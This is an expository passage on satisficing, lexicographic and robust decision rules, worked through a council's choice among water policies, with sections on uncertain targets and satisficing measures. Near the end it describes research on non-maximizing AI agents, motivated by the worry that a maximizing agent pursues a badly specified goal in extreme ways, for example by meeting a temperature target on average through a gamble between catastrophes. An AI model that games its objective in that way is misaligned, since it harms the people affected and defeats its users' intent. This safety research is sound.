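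The rule *S* ≥ 0 is absolute. The council could instead use a comparative rule, which requires an option to achieve at least half of the greatest possible improvement on No change. With the stated weights, Tariff improves on No change by 10 points, Rationing by 7.5 and Subsidy by 2.5, so Rationing would pass and Subsidy would fail. But under the weights in the third row of the table, Rationing is worse than No change and fails. Whether Rationing passes the comparative rule therefore depends on differences in weight that the council can't settle, while its result under the absolute rule stays the same.

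Hurka rejects comparative satisficing for values such as pleasure and contentment, because it would allow someone who could relieve all of a person's pain without sacrificing anything to relieve only part of it. He finds the absolute version attractive for these values, since we ought to help miserable people but have no duty to make contented people ecstatic. He finds it much less plausible for achievement and the development of talent. Someone as gifted as Bach might reach any ordinary threshold with little effort, and it would be odd to conclude that he had no further duty to develop his gifts.

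Hurka is discussing what people ought to do, often for others, and he claims only that intuition favours one principle for each kind of value. Still, his contrast raises a problem for an aggregate score that mixes the two kinds. A single cutoff makes all further improvement optional once the total is high enough, whether in comfort or in achievement. A council that agreed with Hurka could cap the surplus for convenience and leave the surplus for education uncapped. Rough weights don't affect this point, because it concerns how far each value is worth pursuing, not how much that value counts against the others.

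### A ratio of benefit to burden

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, proposes dropping fixed thresholds. The paper discusses the objection that utilitarianism asks too much of people because it requires them always to bring about the best outcome. Slote's remedy was to permit any act whose outcome is good enough. Weber objects that an act's benefit is not always proportional to its burden. A low threshold lets people refuse to do enormous good even when the burden on them would be tiny, and a high one can require great sacrifices for a slight improvement.

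Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a limit on burdens instead. A person may do less than the best only if every better act is both excessively burdensome and more burdensome than what she does. This rules out withholding a benefit that she could provide at no extra burden, which is a moral counterpart of Pettit's point. But Joe Slater objects that it is hard to say when two burdens are equal. If a slight preference can make one act more burdensome than another, someone who dislikes one of three people in a burning building could save only the other two, as long as saving anyone exceeded the limit. If it can't, someone who gives away all her savings is not permitted to choose a charity she cares about over a slightly more effective one. A fixed limit is also a problem when an act just beyond it would do far more good than any act below it.

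The alternative in *When Enough Is Not Enough* is to require a sufficiently high ratio of benefit to burden. The council could use this ratio to decide how much work a better policy is worth. Suppose Tariff would take ten more months of staff time than Subsidy. With the stated weights, it scores 7.5 points higher, a gain of 0.75 points per extra month. If each weight may be off by up to 0.1, the gain could be from 1.5 to 13.5 points, and the ratio from 0.15 to 1.35. Tariff scores higher throughout this range, so the council can be sure it is the better policy but may still not know whether the improvement justifies the extra work.

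## Comparison with lexicographic and all-thresholds rules

The aggregate score and the ratio of benefit to burden both assume that a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. Several well-known rules wholly or partly forbid this. They need no rate of exchange between values, but they lead to very different choices among the water policies.

### Four rules applied to the water policies

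Psychologists call Simon's separate test for each value the *conjunctive* rule, as Goh and Stevens (2021) do in *Attribute-based choice*. With the council's aspiration levels, only Subsidy satisfies this rule.

Under a *lexicographic* rule, the council compares policies on the most important value and moves to the next only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If the council orders the values by weight, it adopts Rationing, which scores 100 for sustainability, without considering health.

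The *thresholded lexicographic* rule sets a threshold for each value except the last and counts scores above the threshold as equal to it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines the rule for software that learns by trial and error. Under this rule, the council uses its aspiration levels as thresholds. It replaces *xᵢ* with min(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*) for the first three values and then compares policies lexicographically.

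On sustainability, Tariff, Subsidy and Rationing all count as 60 and No change scores 40, so No change drops out. On health, Tariff and Subsidy count as 70 and Rationing scores 50, so Rationing drops out. On affordability, Subsidy counts as 50 and Tariff scores 45, which leaves Subsidy.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects* in 1972. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as a price below some cutoff. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) describes how a person draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains, ignoring aspects that all or none of the remaining options have.

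Suppose each aspect is reaching one of the four aspiration levels. Subsidy reaches all four, so it always wins. If the city withdraws Subsidy, the outcome depends on chance. The council draws sustainability first with probability 0.4, which leaves Tariff and Rationing. Tariff then wins because only it reaches the level for health. The council draws health first with probability 0.3, which leaves Tariff and No change. Tariff then wins if the next draw is sustainability, which has probability 4/7. If the council draws affordability or convenience first, only No change survives. Overall, Tariff wins about 57% of the time and No change about 43%. Rationing never wins because it reaches only the level for sustainability, while Tariff reaches the levels for both sustainability and health.

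| Rule | All four policies available | Subsidy withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| All thresholds (conjunctive) | accepts Subsidy | accepts none |
| Strict lexicographic | Rationing | Rationing |
| Thresholded lexicographic | Subsidy | Tariff |
| Elimination by aspects | Subsidy | Tariff 57%, No change 43% |
| Weighted rule, *S* ≥ 0 | accepts Tariff, Subsidy and Rationing | accepts Tariff and Rationing |

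The random draws in Tversky's elimination by aspects represent changes in what a person attends to. Tversky thought that people follow a definite order of aspects on any one occasion, but that the order can differ on the next. Kohli and Jedidi prove that elimination by aspects is equivalent to a lexicographic rule whose order is random in a particular way.

Elimination by aspects handles near-duplicates well. In an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, someone chooses between a recording of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. Suppose she picks Beethoven 52% of the time. If the shop adds an equally good recording of the same symphony, the two Beethoven recordings should mainly split that 52%. Under elimination by aspects, each gets about 26%, and Debussy keeps about 48%.

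The conjunctive rule is easy to confuse with a cutoff on total utility. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) illustrates satisficing with a tourist who takes the first restaurant whose menu, distance, reputation and service are all acceptable. But in the paper's formal model, she takes the first restaurant whose total utility exceeds that of one just meeting all her aspiration levels. Apart from its random terms, this is the weighted rule, so an excellent menu could make up for an unacceptable distance, which the verbal example seems to rule out.

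### A small loss against a large gain

Suppose engineers revise Rationing so that its sustainability score falls from 100 to 99 and its health score rises from 50 to 90. The one-point loss in sustainability corresponds to a quarter of a percentage point of household water use. Suppose also that the council compares a policy that just meets every aspiration level, scoring 60, 70, 50 and 40, with one that misses the first level by a point, scoring 59, 100, 100 and 100.

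| Rule | Rationing or its revision | Just adequate or near miss |
|---|---|---|
| All thresholds (conjunctive) | rejects both | accepts just adequate |
| Strict lexicographic | Rationing | just adequate |
| Thresholded lexicographic | revision | just adequate |
| Elimination by aspects | revision | just adequate |
| Highest aggregate score *S* | revision | near miss |

Under the strict lexicographic rule, no improvement in health can justify losing even one point of sustainability. A threshold removes this strictness only above the aspiration level. Below it, raising sustainability from 59 to 60 still outweighs gains of 30 points in health, 50 in affordability and 60 in convenience combined.

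The weighted rule gives a different result because it assigns a finite weight to every point. Losing a point of sustainability lowers the aggregate score by 0.4, wherever on the scale the loss falls, and gaining 40 points of health raises it by 12. The near miss has an aggregate score of +24.6, against 0 for the just adequate policy.

### Treating small differences as ties

A council could soften the lexicographic rule by ignoring small differences. Goh and Stevens describe a version called the *lexicographic semiorder*, in which two scores count as equal if they differ by no more than a just noticeable amount. For example, the council might ignore differences of up to 20 points.

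Tariff then beats Rationing, because they tie on sustainability and Tariff is 35 points ahead on health. Subsidy beats Tariff, because they tie on the first three values and Subsidy is 22 points ahead on convenience. But Rationing beats Subsidy, because it is 38 points ahead on sustainability. These comparisons form a cycle, so the council has no top-ranked policy.

The strict and thresholded rules can't produce such a cycle. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves that if each criterion gives a complete and consistent ranking, so does their lexicographic combination. Capped scores meet this condition because they are still numbers. Ignoring small differences violates this condition, because Rationing ties with Tariff on sustainability and Tariff ties with Subsidy, yet Rationing beats Subsidy.

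The council could instead allow some *slack*, the amount by which an option may fall short of the best available score. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes is using a threshold, while one who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible is allowing slack. With a slack of 20 points, the council keeps Rationing and Tariff on sustainability, then drops Rationing on health and adopts Tariff. If the city had withdrawn Rationing beforehand, the best sustainability score would have been 80, and Subsidy would have survived the first three values and beaten Tariff on convenience. Unlike with fixed thresholds, the choice between Tariff and Subsidy therefore depends on whether Rationing is available, even though the council adopts Rationing in neither case.

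### Imitating priorities with weights

For a fixed, finite list of options, a weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order if the weights decrease steeply enough. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the standard choice, in which each weight is *B* times the next, for some large number *B*. In its tests, *B* = 2 was enough for the problems solved within the time limit.

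Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 also reproduce the lexicographic order of the water policies. Rationing scores 1,110, Tariff 1,090, Subsidy 930 and No change 820, which is their order on sustainability. But these weights fail when the council considers the revised Rationing, which scores 1,262 and overtakes the original. To reproduce the lexicographic order for every policy with whole-number scores from 0 to 100, the council could set *B* to 101. A point of sustainability would then have a weight of 1,030,301 and a point of convenience a weight of 1. If the council scored policies to a tenth of a point, it could set *B* to 1,001.

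Planners use such weights because a computer can then solve one problem instead of several. For example, *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) weights technicians' completed hours of work so heavily that lower travel costs can never outweigh them. But finding suitable weights can take a long time, as *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* (2018) points out.

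If scores can take any value on a continuous scale, no weights are steep enough. Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a strict lexicographic order in this case. Suppose one did, and consider policies that score either 0 or 100 for health. At each level of sustainability, the policy with 100 must have a higher utility than the policy with 0, so there is a gap between the two utilities. These gaps cannot overlap, because any increase in sustainability, however small, outweighs health. Each gap must therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

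Weights can still find the best option in some problems with infinitely many options. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) notes that in a linear programme, large enough weights give exactly the same optimal solutions as the lexicographic rule. In the standard results, though, how large they must be depends on the constraints. This is compatible with Debreu's result, which concerns the whole ranking, because the weights reproduce only the top of it.

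Lacking a utility function does not make a lexicographic chooser inconsistent, since Mandler's theorem still applies. In 1960 John Chipman proposed representing such preferences by an ordered list of utility functions. The first function that gives two options different values decides between them. Four functions would be enough for the council. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, uses a single function with values in an extended number system. The function multiplies the second score by an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number, and adds the result to the first score. The second value still has a weight, but even its largest possible gain can't offset an ordinary loss on the first.

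### Goal programming with priorities

Lexicographic goal programming ranks goals by priority instead of adding up their weighted shortfalls. The council first minimises the shortfall on sustainability, then minimises the shortfall on health among the policies that tie, and so on. If the problem is linear, the council can do this by solving a series of linear programmes, each preserving the results of the earlier ones.

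For the water policies, this gives the same order as the thresholded lexicographic rule: Subsidy, Tariff, Rationing, No change. The weighted version also puts Subsidy and Tariff first, but it ranks No change above Rationing because No change has a total shortfall of 8 and Rationing has 9. The version with priorities ranks Rationing above No change because Rationing has no shortfall on sustainability. The council could also put several goals on one priority level and weight them within it. It could then allow trade-offs between sustainability and health, for instance, but not between either of them and convenience.

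Goal programming ignores a surplus on convenience, the last value, while Tercan and Prabhu's rule sets no threshold for it. Their rule therefore lets the least important value decide between policies that meet every level, much as Wierzbicki's function can with a small *ε*. Like goal programming, it can't distinguish Subsidy from the larger subsidy, because both have the same convenience score.

### Reasons to refuse trade-offs

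A safety limit gives one reason to refuse trade-offs. If water with more than a certain amount of lead is unsafe to drink, lower bills don't make it safe. Rights can give another reason. Suppose every household has a right to enough water for drinking and washing. The council would violate that right if it cut off a few households to make water slightly cheaper for everyone else, even though doing so could raise the aggregate score if enough people benefited.

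These examples support a minimum rather than strict lexicographic priority. Under the strict rule, a council that puts sustainability first adopts Rationing, accepting a poor health score for water savings far above the aspiration level. If it put health first, it would adopt Tariff. The strict rule protects only the top value. Under the thresholded rule, the council would adopt Subsidy whatever order it used. Tercan and Prabhu note more generally that the order of importance does not matter when one option meets every threshold.

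Another reason is that the values may have no common measure. Tercan and Prabhu observe that designers often have to compare quantities such as money, time and carbon emissions, and that setting weights for them takes a lot of expertise and preparation. They also object that maximising a weighted sum can reach only some of the undominated options. Subsidy is undominated, but no positive weights would make the maximiser choose it.

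Lexicographic priority is a poor way to express the belief that two values can't be compared. It compares them in an extreme way, by treating any loss on one as worse than any loss on the other. A council that doesn't know how many points of health a point of sustainability is worth has no grounds for saying that no gain in health could make up for losing that point. The conjunctive rule doesn't require that claim, because it doesn't rank the values.

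There is a modest argument for priorities when people agree on the order of the weights but not on their size, as in the hiring committee example that Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005) give in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice*. They study options whose features are either present or absent, and a version of elimination by aspects that takes the features in order of importance. One option *cumulatively dominates* another if, counting features from the most important down, its running total is never lower. Its weighted sum is then at least as high under any weights in that order.

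If some option cumulatively dominates all the others, this version of elimination always chooses one that does. Baucells and colleagues calculate that such options remain fairly common even when there are many features, while options that dominate all others in the ordinary sense can become very rare. Their calculations assume randomly generated features, and they leave continuous scores as an open problem. The order of the weights doesn't always determine the choice. When Subsidy is unavailable, Tariff's running totals of aspiration levels met are 1, 2, 2 and 2, and those of No change are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Because Tariff is ahead at first but behind at the end, the choice between them depends on the size of the weights.

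### What the refusal costs

Under a strict lexicographic rule, lower-ranked values almost never affect the choice. If two policies had random whole-number scores from 0 to 100, each equally likely, they would tie on sustainability about 1% of the time. Health would matter only in those cases, and affordability in about one case in 10,000. More precise forecasts would make ties even rarer, so health would affect fewer of the council's decisions just because its engineers had become better at measuring water use.

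Thresholds give lower-ranked values more influence by creating more ties, but only when more than one policy reaches a level. If the council raised the level for sustainability to 100, only Rationing would reach it, and the thresholded rule would give the same result as the strict one. The same happens if a severe drought puts every policy below that level, because the best sustainability score then decides unless there is a tie.

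Thresholds also make choices sensitive to small errors. If a new forecast lowered Subsidy's sustainability score from 62 to 59, the council would accept nothing under the conjunctive rule and would switch to Tariff under the thresholded one. That three-point drop represents three-quarters of a percentage point of water use. Subsidy would still pass under the weighted rule, because its aggregate score would fall only from +2 to +0.8. The weighted rule also has a cutoff, at *S* = 0, but a small shortfall on one value affects the result only when the total is already close to zero.

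Thresholds also cause a problem when software makes a series of decisions, because whether a value needs more points depends on how many the software has already collected. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies thresholded priorities to city driving, using a learning method that judges each action only by the rewards still to come. Tercan and Prabhu found that existing methods of this kind perform poorly in many cases, including common tasks in which the main objective is to reach a destination. With a weighted sum, the software can ignore past rewards because rewards simply add up, unless the running totals have caps or floors.

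### What a weighted rule with veto floors keeps

A weighted rule with veto floors rejects any option that falls below a floor, as the conjunctive rule does, and otherwise allows trade-offs between values, as the weighted sum does. With a floor of 60 for health, the council still accepts the near miss that scores 59, 100, 100 and 100. This rule keeps the conjunctive rule's abrupt changes only at the floors it sets, instead of at all four aspiration levels.

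Like the lexicographic rules, this rule sets a strict priority, but only one: meeting the floor comes before everything else. Debreu's result does not rule out a utility function here, because the first criterion has only two levels. The aggregate score ranges over 100 points, from −59 to +41. If the council added a bonus of 101 points for meeting the floor, every policy that met it would score higher than every policy that did not, even on a continuous scale.

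If the council has several floors and no policy both meets them all and reaches *S* ≥ 0, it could also borrow a priority order from the lexicographic rule and drop the lowest-ranked floor first. For example, no policy passes if the council adds a floor of 50 for convenience to its floor for health. A council that ranked health above convenience would drop the convenience floor, and could then adopt either Tariff or Subsidy.

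## When outcomes are uncertain

So far the council has treated its scores as known, but many of them depend on events that nobody controls. Suppose a new reservoir would have an aggregate score of +20 if the coming years are wet and −10 if they are dry, with both equally likely. A programme of pipe repairs would score +1 either way. Decision theorists call an option like the reservoir a *lottery*, because its outcome depends on chance with known probabilities. Whether a lottery is good enough depends on which feature of it the council tests.

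### One lottery, several tests

| | Reservoir | Pipe repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected *S* | +5 | +1 |
| Chance that *S* ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected min(*S*, 0) | −5 | 0 |

If the council requires an expected score of at least 0, both projects pass, and the reservoir has the higher expected score. If it requires an 80% chance of success, only the repairs pass. The repairs also have a higher expected value of min(*S*, 0).

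With known outcomes, a council that accepted any *S* ≥ 0 behaved like one that maximised min(*S*, 0). With lotteries, the two can choose differently. A council content with an expected score of 0 is indifferent between the reservoir and the repairs, while one that maximises expected min(*S*, 0) prefers the repairs because a surplus in wet years does not offset a shortfall in dry ones.

The other two tests can also rank projects differently. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −50, and another has an even chance of +1 or −1. The first is more likely to succeed, but its expected shortfall is 5 points, against half a point for the second. Looking only at the chance of success makes sense when every failure is equally bad, as in Borch's model of a firm trying to avoid bankruptcy, but less sense for a council that would much rather miss its target by 1 point than by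 50.

### Meeting every level on average

Averages can be more misleading when there are several values. Suppose a policy has an even chance of scoring 100 for health and 0 for affordability, or 0 for health and 100 for affordability. If both aspiration levels are 50, the policy's expected scores meet both levels, but neither possible outcome does. The council would accept the policy if it applied Simon's rule to the expected scores, and reject it if it applied the rule to either outcome.

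The weighted rule without a cap doesn't have this problem. With equal weights, *S* is 0 in both outcomes, and in general the expected value of *S* equals the *S* of the expected scores. But with a cap of 10 points, each outcome scores −20, while the expected scores still give 0. A council that uses caps or floors therefore has to apply them to each possible outcome before averaging. Otherwise a very good score in one outcome can offset a very bad one in another, which the cap was meant to prevent.

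Checking the chance of success for each value separately isn't enough either. Suppose a second policy has an even chance of scoring 100 on both values or 0 on both. Under this policy and the previous one, each value has a 50% chance of reaching its level, but the chance of reaching both levels is 50% under this policy and 0 under the previous one.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* that maximising the chance of meeting a target is mathematically equivalent to maximising expected utility if the target may be uncertain.

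Suppose a regulator will later announce the aggregate score that the council's project must reach. Call this unknown target *T*, and let *U*(*x*) be the probability that *T* is no higher than *x*. A project certain to score *x* then has probability *U*(*x*) of meeting the target. If the score is uncertain, the probability is the average of *U*(*x*) over the possible scores, which is the project's expected utility with *U* as the utility function.

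The argument also works in reverse. A bounded utility function that never falls as the score rises can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Apart from a technical condition on jumps, it then has all the properties of a probability distribution for a target.

The three tests of the reservoir correspond to three beliefs about *T*, as long as all scores lie between −10 and +20.

| Belief about the target | Chance for the reservoir | Chance for the repairs | Equivalent test |
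|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0 | 0.5 | 1 | chance that *S* ≥ 0 |
| equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 0 | 0.5 | 1 | expected min(*S*, 0) |
| equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +20 | 0.5 | 0.37 | expected *S* |

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a similar result for Savage's theory, in which people supply their own probabilities. If someone's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from them whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi argue that people find targets easier to understand than utilities.

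Targets can also explain attitudes to risk. A risk-averse person has a utility function that flattens as outcomes improve, which in terms of targets means that she thinks low targets are more likely than high ones. If she thinks the target is probably close to what she already has, her utility function is S-shaped, and she avoids risks when she stands to gain and takes them when she stands to lose. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to behave this way.

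The target is less clear when no regulator sets one. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three possibilities: what the person could get by walking away from the choice, a minimum she needs but doesn't know exactly, or what she considers fair for someone in her position. They admit that none of these seems completely convincing. Despite the equivalence, the person is still a maximiser rather than a satisficer, because she looks for the option with the highest chance of success.

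It also requires that the target be independent of the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor who needs a higher return when inflation is high. Suppose she needs 9% if inflation is high and 3% if it is low, and high and low inflation are equally likely. One portfolio returns 10% when inflation is high and 4% when it is low, and another does the opposite. Both have an even chance of returning 4% or 10%, so no utility function that depends only on the return can distinguish them. Yet the first always meets her target, while the second meets it only half the time. She can deal with this by setting a separate target for each level of inflation. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, accordingly treat expected utility as a special case of choosing by the chance of beating a benchmark.

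### Several uncertain targets

When a choice involves several values, someone has to specify which combinations of targets count as success. If a house buyer needs an acceptable price, location and set of facilities, and the three are independent, her chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each target. If those chances are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, her chance of success is about 0.34.

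Bordley and LiCalzi also consider a buyer who is satisfied with a house if its price is reasonable *or* if both its location and its facilities are good enough. Her chance of success is 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.82. Engineers use the same arithmetic to calculate how likely a machine is to keep running. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares some preferences over several targets to systems in series, where one failed part stops the whole system, and others to systems in parallel, where one working part is enough.

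Under Simon's rule, even when every target is essential, the buyer can trade the chance of meeting one target against the chance of meeting another. If the chance of an acceptable price rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of an acceptable location can fall from 0.7 to 0.525 without changing the overall chance of meeting both targets. Once she knows the actual price and location, she still won't accept an unacceptable location in return for a low price.

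The council's weighted rule fits this scheme if success means *S* ≥ 0. But the council then can't multiply the separate chances of meeting each target, because a surplus on one value can make up for a shortfall on another. It has to calculate *S* for each possible outcome and add up the probabilities of those that pass. The rule also takes margins into account, so it goes beyond what *Decision making with multiattribute performance targets* (2007) calls being target-oriented, which means caring only about whether each value meets its target.

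### Satisficing measures

The chance of success belongs to a family called satisficing measures. *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* (Brown and Sim, 2009) defines them as measures that score an uncertain investment by its ability to reach a financial goal. *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking* (Huang, 2018) sets out the formal definition. Let *X* be the payoff minus the target, which for the council is *S*. A satisficing measure gives *X* a score between 0 and a maximum of either 1 or infinity, and has four properties.

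- *Attainment content*: an option that is certain to reach the target gets the maximum score.
- *Non-attainment apathy*: an option that is certain to miss the target scores 0.
- *Monotonicity*: an option that does at least as well as another in every circumstance scores at least as high.
- *Gain continuity*: adding a tiny amount to the payoff in every circumstance cannot make the score jump.

The chance that *S* ≥ 0 has all four properties. Expected *S* lacks the first two, since it distinguishes a certain +1 from a certain +20 and a certain −1 from a certain −10. Expected min(*S*, 0) ignores differences between certain successes but not between certain failures, so it violates apathy. A satisficing measure can't help a council find the least bad policy when all are sure to fail, because every policy scores 0.

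Brown and Sim show that their satisficing measures are dual to measures of risk. Investors often choose a tolerance for risk, such as the worst 5% of outcomes, and then calculate the average of those outcomes. A satisficing measure can reverse this calculation by fixing the target and finding the strictest tolerance at which the option meets it. One version equals 1 minus the smallest share of worst outcomes whose average reaches the target.

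For the reservoir, the worst half of outcomes averages −10. The worst 75% averages exactly 0, because it contains twice as much probability of −10 as of +20. The reservoir therefore scores 0.25. The score in this version depends on the size of a failure, so if dry years brought −15 instead, the reservoir would score only 0.125, although its chance of success would still be 0.5.

The measure based on the worst outcomes also treats diversification better than the chance of success does. Suppose each of two independent projects has a 90% chance of +4 and a 10% chance of −20. If the council divides its budget equally between them, and its score is the average of the two, it succeeds only when both projects do. The chance of success falls from 90% to 81%, even though the chance of a −20 result falls from 10% to 1%. The measure based on the worst outcomes is 0.4 both for either project alone and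 for the combination. Brown and Sim propose a class of measures that reward diversification.

They argue that people find it much more natural to state a target than a tolerance for risk. *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory* (Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, 2009) develops an approach that likewise needs only an aspiration level. It accommodates a pattern of choice that Daniel Ellsberg made famous and that expected utility theory cannot explain. People who win if they draw a red ball usually prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions.

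### Good enough under the widest range of errors

In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that many ordinary choices resemble the second urn. A 17-year-old who wants to study biology can compare colleges by a weighted sum of scores, but the scores are guesses, her interests may change, and she has no sound basis for judging how probable her errors are. They recommend *robust satisficing*, in which she decides what would be good enough and then chooses the college that stays good enough under the widest range of errors.

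Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* makes this precise. The decision maker starts from her best estimates and supposes they could be wrong by up to *h*. An option's *robustness* is the largest *h* at which its outcome is acceptable even with the least favourable errors, and she prefers the most robust option.

To apply this to the water policies, the council has to judge the relative size of the errors in each policy's scores. Suppose it knows subsidies well, has less experience with rationing and has never tried peak-hour pricing. It therefore sets one unit of error at 1 point in each of Subsidy's scores, 5 points in each of Rationing's and 10 points in each of Tariff's. Because the weights add up to 1, *h* units of error can lower *S* by at most *h* for Subsidy, 5*h* for Rationing and 10*h* for Tariff. Tariff's robustness for *S* ≥ 0 is then 9.5/10, or 0.95.

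| Required *S* | Tariff | Rationing | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | fails without any error |

The council should adopt Subsidy if it requires a score of at least 0, Rationing if it requires at least 2 and Tariff if it requires at least 5. A higher requirement makes every policy less robust and favours policies with higher estimated scores, even if those estimates are less reliable.

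Robust satisficing differs from *minimax*, which chooses the option with the best worst case. If the council allowed for one unit of error, the worst-case scores would be −0.5 for Tariff, +2 for Rationing and +1 for Subsidy, so minimax would choose Rationing. Robust satisficing with a required score of 0 chooses Subsidy, which stays acceptable with up to two units of error. Schwartz and colleagues add that people sometimes can't use minimax because they can't say what the worst case is.

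### Objections to robust satisficing

One objection is that the method implicitly relies on probabilities, because the student seems to need some idea of how likely her estimates are to be wrong before she can call one college more robust than another. Schwartz and colleagues reply that she only has to compare how much can go wrong at each college before she is dissatisfied. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them, however likely they are to leave.

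This reply works only if the changes are comparable. If Brown's three biologists were all about to retire and Swarthmore's had just arrived, Brown could lose more staff but would not be the safer choice. The council faces the same difficulty. If it counted one point of error as one unit for every policy, robustness would equal *S*, and it would choose Tariff, as a weighted-sum maximiser does. Subsidy ranks higher only because the council treats a 10-point error in Tariff's scores as comparable to a 1-point error in Subsidy's. The council doesn't need exact probabilities to make that judgement, but it is hard to see how it could defend it without any view of which errors are more plausible.

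A related difficulty is that the method measures robustness outwards from the best estimate. If that estimate is far from the truth, an option that tolerates large errors around it may still fail, and one that looked fragile may succeed. The method is meant for people who don't know how wrong their estimate is, so they can't rule this out.

A critic might also say that the student is still maximising utility, with confidence as one of the things she values. Schwartz and colleagues answer that confidence is an assessment she makes before the outcome, not part of the outcome. If she adds a measure of risk to her utility function anyway, that measure rests on estimates that may be wrong, so she should ask how robust the new function is. In their view, this doesn't lead to an infinite regress because she can stop once she has judged what she knows and what she doesn't. They concede that she is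 still maximising her confidence in a good enough outcome. She satisfices on the outcome and maximises on robustness, so the method doesn't justify choosing an option that is worse in both respects.

Their case is weaker where good probability estimates are available. They argue that under certain conditions more robustness also means a higher probability of a satisfactory outcome, but then the student could aim for that probability directly. The applications they list in conservation, forestry, engineering and monetary policy show that people can use info-gap theory in many fields, but not that it led to better results than the alternatives.

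### Reaching a target over a series of decisions

Many decisions come in series, such as a water budget that the council revises every year. Expected totals are easy to handle, because they are the sum of the expected results of each step. The chance of reaching a target is harder to handle, because the right action at each step depends on how far the total still is from the target.

Suppose the city has two years to save 10 units of water. A safe measure saves 4 units a year. A risky measure has a 0.3 probability of saving 10 units in a year and otherwise saves nothing, so it saves 3 on average. A council that maximises the expected total takes the safe measure twice and is certain to save 8 units, 2 short of its target. A council that maximises its chance of reaching the target takes the risky measure in the first year and, if that fails, again in the second, which gives it a 51% chance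 of success (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3).

In the second year, the council has to know whether it still needs 10 units or none. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) includes this information in the calculation. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The method adds the target to the state, which turns the chance of a total at or below the target into an ordinary expected total. Standard techniques can then minimise this chance by working backwards from the last step. This makes the problem larger, because the same situation becomes many states, one for each amount still to be collected.

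### Passing aspiration sets from step to step

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design software agents that are judged by expected totals but don't maximise them. They worry that an agent told to maximise a badly specified goal will pursue it in extreme or unintended ways. The user gives their agent an *aspiration set*, the set of expected totals that the user would accept. In their example, someone wants 10 pieces of fruit, any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single score, because the set already contains the trade-offs that the user allows.

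An aspiration set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. The council's rule meets this condition, even with caps and veto floors, so the council could use it to define the set. The agent would then apply the caps and floors to expected totals, which has the drawback described above.

The agent first works out what it can achieve. With one value, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach from each state. It can also reach every expected total in between by choosing at random between policies. With two values, it uses three reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle. Each further value requires one more policy.

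At each step, the agent selects one candidate action freely and one in the direction of each corner. For each candidate, it moves its aspiration set to where it could still reach it after taking that action, shrinking the set if necessary. It then assigns probabilities to the candidates so that the average of these new sets stays inside the original one, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible. When it sees the result of its action, it adjusts the set again and repeats the process.

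An online account of the research project SatisfIA, to which this work belongs, illustrates the version for one value with a shopping trip. An agent can walk to a market, which always succeeds, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with a probability of 2/3. At the market it can buy 3 or 6 apples. Its aspiration is to bring home 3 apples on average. If it walks, it can buy 3. If it takes public transport, it has to aim for an average of 4.5 at the market, because 2/3 × 4.5 = 3, so it buys 3 or 6 with equal probability. Both plans fulfil the aspiration, although under the second the agent brings home nothing a third of the time.

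### What the agent can guarantee

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected totals will lie in the aspiration set if the chosen reference policies make this achievable. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent never returns to a state it has left and knows the correct probabilities. If public transport actually reached the market in time on only half of its trips, the agent aiming for 4.5 apples there would bring home 2.25 on average instead of 3. Most of the computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. Dima and colleagues have not proved a limit on the time needed to find the reference policies, but their experiments on random problems suggest that it is manageable.

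The guarantee covers only averages. The SatisfIA project gives the example of an agent asked to restore the average global temperature of pre-industrial times, which could meet the target in expectation by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project designed its method to avoid such extremes, but the guarantee does not exclude them. Milder failures can also occur. If an agent can buy up to one apple a day and should have one after two days, it may toss a coin each day and, half the time, end up with either none or two.

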